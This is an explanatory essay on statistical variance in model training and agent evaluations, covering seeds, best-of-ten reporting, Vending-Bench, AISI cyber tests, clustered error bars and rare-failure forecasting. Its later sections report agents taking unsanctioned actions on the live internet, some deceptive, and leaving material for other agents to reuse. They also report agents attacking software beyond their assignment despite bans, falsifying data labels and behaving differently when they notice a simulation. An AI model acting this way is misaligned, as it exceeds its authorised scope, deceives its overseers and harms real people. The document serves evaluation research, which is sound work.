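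Retraining an unchanged recipe from new seeds is the control for a comparison like this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the resulting spread as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". In that project, the spread was roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. But Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, and the spread between seeds was generally well below the 95% error bar. Because the ratio varies, researchers have to measure the spread for their own recipe.

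Safety behaviour can vary more than average scores suggest. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs of each model on harmless data, identical except for the seed. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines an effect in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Of 12 openly available models, only two did so consistently across seeds. In the other ten, the effect was either absent or dependent on the seed. Where it depended on the seed, a researcher with a single run could easily have concluded that the model always shows the effect or that it never does.

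Chang and colleagues separated the effects of the training data from those of the run. They trained three models from scratch on each of 25 data sets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training in separate runs, producing 150 models. How often a model refused harmful requests depended strongly on its data, but which requests it refused depended far more on the particular run. When they compared two data sets using one model from each, they ranked the overall refusal rates in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time.

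### The best of ten seeds

Retraining reveals good luck as well as bad. Suppose a team trains ten networks from different seeds and reports only the best score. A reader who trains an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of beating that score, because each of the 11 networks is equally likely to score highest. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties.

If the scores follow a bell curve, we can also work out how much the report exaggerates. The chance that all ten scores stay below some level is the tenth power of the chance that one does. For the level that the best run has an even chance of exceeding, a single run must stay below it with probability 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%. That level is 1.50 standard deviations above the average. The mean of the best score is slightly higher:

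expected best of ten = average + 1.54 × standard deviation

The figure is 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three runs and 2.51 for the best of 100. Madaan and colleagues show how much the effect varies between tests, using ten models that are small and weak by current standards.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Expected best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.1% | 0.12 | 70.3% |
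| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 25.9% | 0.49 | 26.6% |
| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | 11.9% | 1.75 | 14.6% |

Reporting only the best of ten runs exaggerates the score negligibly on HellaSwag. On HumanEval, a recipe that solves about 19 or 20 problems on average would appear to solve 24, an improvement of more than a fifth without any change to the method. With the spread of 6.9 points from *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the best of ten runs would score over ten points above the average.

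Henderson and colleagues complained that papers on reinforcement learning often reported only the top few of several runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known code collections included routines that searched for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) treats the choice of seeds as a multiple-comparisons problem, which also arises when someone searches a map of climate trends for the worst mismatch.

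A high score can still reflect a better network. One can check by choosing the best networks on one set of questions and testing them on another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports this test for 1,000 further training runs of BERT. The top 15% on the first set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the second. On a bell curve, the top 15% average about 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as the best of ten. If their advantage had carried over in full, it would have been about 1.2 points, so nearly all of their advantage on the first set came from luck with particular questions.

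Networks trained from different seeds differed much more for a larger version of BERT, and most of the difference was real, so choosing the best run would have produced a better network. A team may reasonably train ten networks and release the best one, provided that it tests that network again on new questions. It shouldn't present its score as what the method usually achieves.

### What smaller replicas can stand in for

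Each of Madaan and colleagues' ten models had 7 billion weights and took about 15,000 hours to train on an A100 graphics chip, according to Chang and colleagues. Training all ten on a single chip would take about 17 years. Showing that fewer than 1% of seeds fail would require 300 runs without a failure, or 4.5 million chip-hours. Frontier models take far more computation, so developers rarely train one twice, and outsiders usually see the result of a single seed.

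The obvious substitute for retraining a large model is to retrain a smaller one. Small models are a good guide to how training normally proceeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that several measures of what the models had learned developed in nearly the same way at every size. But small models are less reliable for estimating how much results vary between seeds. The 32-billion-weight coding model varied less than the 7-billion one, whereas the larger BERT varied more than the smaller. In *PolyPythias*, the 40 clean runs at the smaller sizes gave no sign of the two failures at the largest. The behaviour being studied may also be missing from small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models that showed it consistently were concentrated among the largest.

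Small models can still help diagnose a large run. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide training into stages, and the two bad runs passed through the stages in an abnormal order. Stages defined on models with as few as 31 million weights could pick out both bad runs among the 410-million-weight models, but stages defined on the smallest models could not. A reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method would save at most a sixth of the compute used by a bad run.

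Another way to save money is to train the full-size model once and repeat only the later stages. These runs can understate the variation because they share a starting point, like the climate ensemble whose 30 members all began with nearly the same ocean. Chang and colleagues found that two rounds of safety training applied to one underlying model produced almost the same pattern of refusals. A developer who repeated only the safety training would conclude that the pattern was stable, although retraining from scratch would have changed it. Starting new runs from late in the first stage is also likely to understate the variation, since Kwok and colleagues found that small changes matter most at the beginning.

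Chang and colleagues' largest models had only 1 billion weights, so nobody knows whether refusals in frontier models depend as much on the training run. Until someone checks, a developer who retrains a model on the same data should repeat the safety tests, because the old results may not apply to the new version.

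## AI agents run many times on the same task

Retraining a large language model is too expensive to do often, but running a finished one again is fairly cheap, so repeat runs are the natural test for agents. Agents are language models that act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, usually over many steps. One early mistake can spoil every later step, so an agent's failures can look bizarre, and its developer can plausibly call any one of them a fluke.

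### What changes from run to run

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one at random, so two runs with identical weights and instructions can diverge at the first word. An investigator can rely on that randomness alone to vary the runs, or also change the starting state of the environment (the files, money or messages the agent finds there), the wording of the instructions, or the task.

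| What changes between runs | Bad-luck explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random draws of words | The agent usually does this job properly |
| Starting state of the environment | It began from an awkward position |
| Wording of the instructions | The instructions happened to mislead it |
| Task | It does well at most other jobs |

If an agent fails 90 of 100 identical repeats of a task, unlucky random sampling can't explain the failures, but the task's wording still could, because it was the same in every run.

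### Five attempts at running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models on running a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate the machine. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, get the machine filled, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The main score is the agent's final net worth, counting unsold stock at cost.

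Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times from the same starting position. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' emails, and random noise affected what customers bought, so the agent's surroundings varied between runs as well as its own words. These are four of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier and long since superseded.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Runs that made money |
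|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

The averages are misleading because results varied widely between runs. Claude's two unsuccessful runs each ended with $476 to $500, so its other three must have averaged about $3,375. Gemini 1.5 Flash finished above $500 on average even though four of its five runs collapsed within days without making a sale.

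Five runs are also too few to rank the models by reliability. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%, and four in five with 38% to 96%. Backlund and Petersson say that every model had five runs, but in the original table, the average and worst results for Gemini 2.0 Pro are identical to the cent, and its average and lowest sales are also identical. That row almost certainly comes from a single run.

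A human volunteer played once, for five hours, and finished with a net worth of $844, a gain of $344. That is higher than every model's worst run, but the comparison is unfair because the worst of five runs would average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean if scores followed a bell curve. The volunteer thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely on any further attempt, which is plausible but untested.

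The collapses usually began in the same way. A wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper program to fill the machine. The goods arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in Claude's shortest run the agent declared the business closed and emailed the FBI to report the continuing $2 fee as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool commands in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them. A few runs recovered, but most did not.

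Claude's three good runs show that it could handle deliveries, so its developer could fairly call a particular mix-up unlucky. But every order carries the same risk. If an agent has only a 2% chance of derailing at each delivery, it will still derail in about 45% of runs with 30 orders, because its chance of getting through all of them is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

Running out of memory could also explain the failures, since the agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history. Backlund and Petersson checked whether sales stopped when that memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. On average, Claude's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Nine models are too few for a precise correlation, but those gaps make it unlikely that a full memory caused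 most collapses.

They also varied the starting state, with five GPT-4o mini runs per setting. Cutting the initial balance to $100 reduced sales considerably. Raising it to $2,500 seemed to help slightly, but the runs varied too much to be sure. A daily fee of $5 ended every run within 100 simulated days, but removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent tended to let days pass without acting. Easier conditions therefore didn't clearly improve this model's results, though stronger models might have responded differently.

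Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which covers a full simulated year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers and delays. Its headline score is still the average of five runs, so it can't distinguish a model that earns steadily from one that makes a large profit in four runs and collapses in the other. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending simulation, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

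### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, some involving deception, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

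Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The usual margin of error works poorly when failures are few, so it is better to use Wilson's formula, in which *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With these numbers it becomes (0.0977 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315, or about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The 8.2% is calculated correctly, but it isn't the failure rate of any model, because all 19 actions came from two of the seven models. The two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol occurred in a single run, so Anthropic's Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs.

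| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, the same rate would have produced about 26 bad runs instead of ten.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used. A failure that builds on an earlier one is not independent of it. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent, and Red Sky Alliance, a security group, reports that AISI calls its figure a count and not a rate. The count shows that the behaviour was possible, but it is a poor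 basis for predicting the next 122 runs.

The test conditions suggest several other explanations. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its permitted scope. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions also named the networks the agents could attack but didn't specify how they could use the internet. To measure how much this missing rule mattered, AISI would have had to run the same challenge with a clear rule.

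### The same situation with a clearer rule

AISI made that comparison later in a simulation, where other language models generated the responses to the agent's commands so that it couldn't reach any real network. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the results from OpenAI's system card, the company's published account of the model's testing. GPT-6 Astra tried to attack software outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they prohibited internet use.

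A thirtyfold drop can't be due to sampling luck. Blaming the instructions is therefore mostly right for this test, though two agents ignored an explicit ban.

The rates also depend on where the runs began. AISI started the agent in difficult challenges where earlier attempts had failed. This is a sensible way to find rare behaviour, since an agent that can solve its task easily has little reason to go out of bounds. But it means the 12% is a rate for hard situations, not for all tasks.

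AISI's own report, published on 28 September 2026, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, did so in 29.2%. Completed attacks should be rarer than attempted ones, so the 29.2% and the 12% must come from different scenarios or settings. In both accounts, clearer instructions did not stop all of the attacks.

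These figures are not rates for ordinary use, because public versions of the models have their safeguards on and most users set easier tasks that give no obvious reason to attack anything. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results. The agent often noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial, and it may have behaved differently as a result. Extra runs can't correct for this because every run takes place in the simulation. AISI also cautions that other models have wrongly declared a real environment to be simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so an agent won't necessarily behave well when its surroundings are real.

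After the July incident, AISI said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts and had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

### Many runs but few tasks

OpenAI's own comparison of the two models had the opposite result. Gooding reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In a third test, Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deception in AI systems, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. So GPT-6 Astra looks far better than its predecessor in these two tests and far worse in AISI's. Chance is a poor explanation for gaps this wide. The tests put the models in different situations, and repeating any one test would only make that test's result more precise.

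A week after release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Statisticians describe repeated runs of one task as a cluster, because their results tend to resemble each other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended that developers report error bars on test scores and calculate them by cluster when questions are related. For a test in which every task has the same number of runs, the uncertainty in the average score has two parts:

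variance of the average = (variance between tasks / number of tasks) + (average variance within a task / total number of runs)

Running each task more often reduces only the second part. The first part shrinks only if the test has more tasks.

A benchmark of Android programming shows how large the difference can be. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* gives GPT-6 Astra a pass rate of 28.0% over repeated runs of 30 tasks, with a range of 13.3% to 42.0%. A range that wide implies that pass rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, so the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. Under that assumption, the formula gives these 95% margins.

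| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Margin around 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | ±16.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | ±14.5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | ±14.3 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±5.1 points |

With 30 tasks, going from one run per task to a hundred barely reduces the margin of error, whereas running 300 different tasks once each cuts it by about two-thirds. Someone who treated ten runs of each of the 30 tasks as 300 independent trials would report a margin of ±5.1 points, when the correct margin is ±14.5.

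The right margin of error depends on the claim. If the developer cares only about these 30 tasks, the first part of the formula drops out, and ten runs of each give ±2.3 points. That margin is appropriate for judging whether the agent was unlucky on this test, but too narrow for estimating how it would do on Android programming in general.

AISI has since released tools for both parts of the problem. HiBayES (2025) is a statistical method that models how runs are grouped within tasks. Optstop (2026) keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Stopping early saves money on repeated runs, but it can't make up for having too few tasks.

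Repeated runs can also all be affected by the same mistake in the test. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

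Good luck can't explain 23 successes in a row. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. The mistake was the same in every run, so repeating the runs couldn't uncover it, and the results don't show how often the agents would succeed without it. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, which will separate breaking in from what the agents do once inside.

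### Succeeding every time

An average pass rate can make an unreliable agent look good. Someone who hands an agent the same kind of job every day wants to know how often it will succeed on every occasion. If each run independently succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that eight in a row succeed is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Developers more often report the opposite measure, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of several attempts. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.2% within four attempts on a test of reverse engineering. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 70%, because 1 − 0.3⁴ is 99.2%. The agent would then succeed in all four attempts on only 24% of tasks. Counting a single success as a pass suits a test of what an agent can do, since an attacker may need only one, but it is a poor guide for someone who has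 to rely on the agent.

The all-runs measure can also help to check a bad-luck explanation. Here are three agents that each pass 90% of runs on average.

| How the failures are spread | Tasks passed in all eight runs |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 90% chance of success | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half have an 80% chance | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 90% |

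Retrying a failed task will usually work for the first agent, because its failures are chance events that could happen on any task, but it won't help the last agent, whose failures have nothing to do with chance. If a developer reports only the 90% average, readers can't tell which of these agents she has.

Estimating the chance of eight successes in a row takes many runs, because raising the single-run success rate to the eighth power magnifies any error in it. Nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 98%, so the chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from 2% to 86%.

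### Failures too rare for the test

False labels appeared in 17 of GPT-6 Astra's 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%. A test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the problem. Even much rarer failures will happen in a popular model because it answers so many requests. If one response in 100,000 is dangerous, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 1% chance of catching one, but 100,000 responses in use have a 63% chance of including at least one. A developer would be wrong to call that failure bad luck when it was more likely than not at that scale.

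In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurs. They measure how close each query came to causing one. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request once but still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying each time someone repeats it. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

The method works as follows.

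1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the population that the model will face in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query.
3. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

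The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes rare maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the plot is approximately straight. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln *p* for the worst query then shrinks by roughly the same factor.

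In this made-up example, the first two rows are measurements, and the last two extend them by multiplying by 0.75 each time.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

A test of 1,000 queries turns up nothing alarming, but a set of 100,000 queries probably includes one that would produce a failure after a few hundred tries.

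Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. They tested two older versions of Claude and their base models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

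The remaining forecasts can be very wrong. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through only ten points is sensitive to which queries were sampled, and that a small sample may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The method is more useful for warning that a danger is growing than for certifying that a risk is below some limit.

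It also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same population. The study guaranteed this by drawing both from one large pool, and it included no attacker who learned from failed attempts. Real users learn from failed attempts and share what works. The agents in AISI's July runs did the same when they reused what earlier agents had left behind.

Applying the method to long agent runs would be expensive. For a short text, the researchers could calculate the chance of a particular response directly from the model's word probabilities, but an agent's chance of failure usually has to be estimated from repeated runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, running 1,000 starting situations 100 times each would cost about $16.8 million, and 100 runs of each could barely detect a 1% chance of failure.

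An investigator has to specify a behaviour before estimating its probability. AISI based its September simulations on earlier incidents, so it knew what to look for. It calls finding failures that no previous model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".
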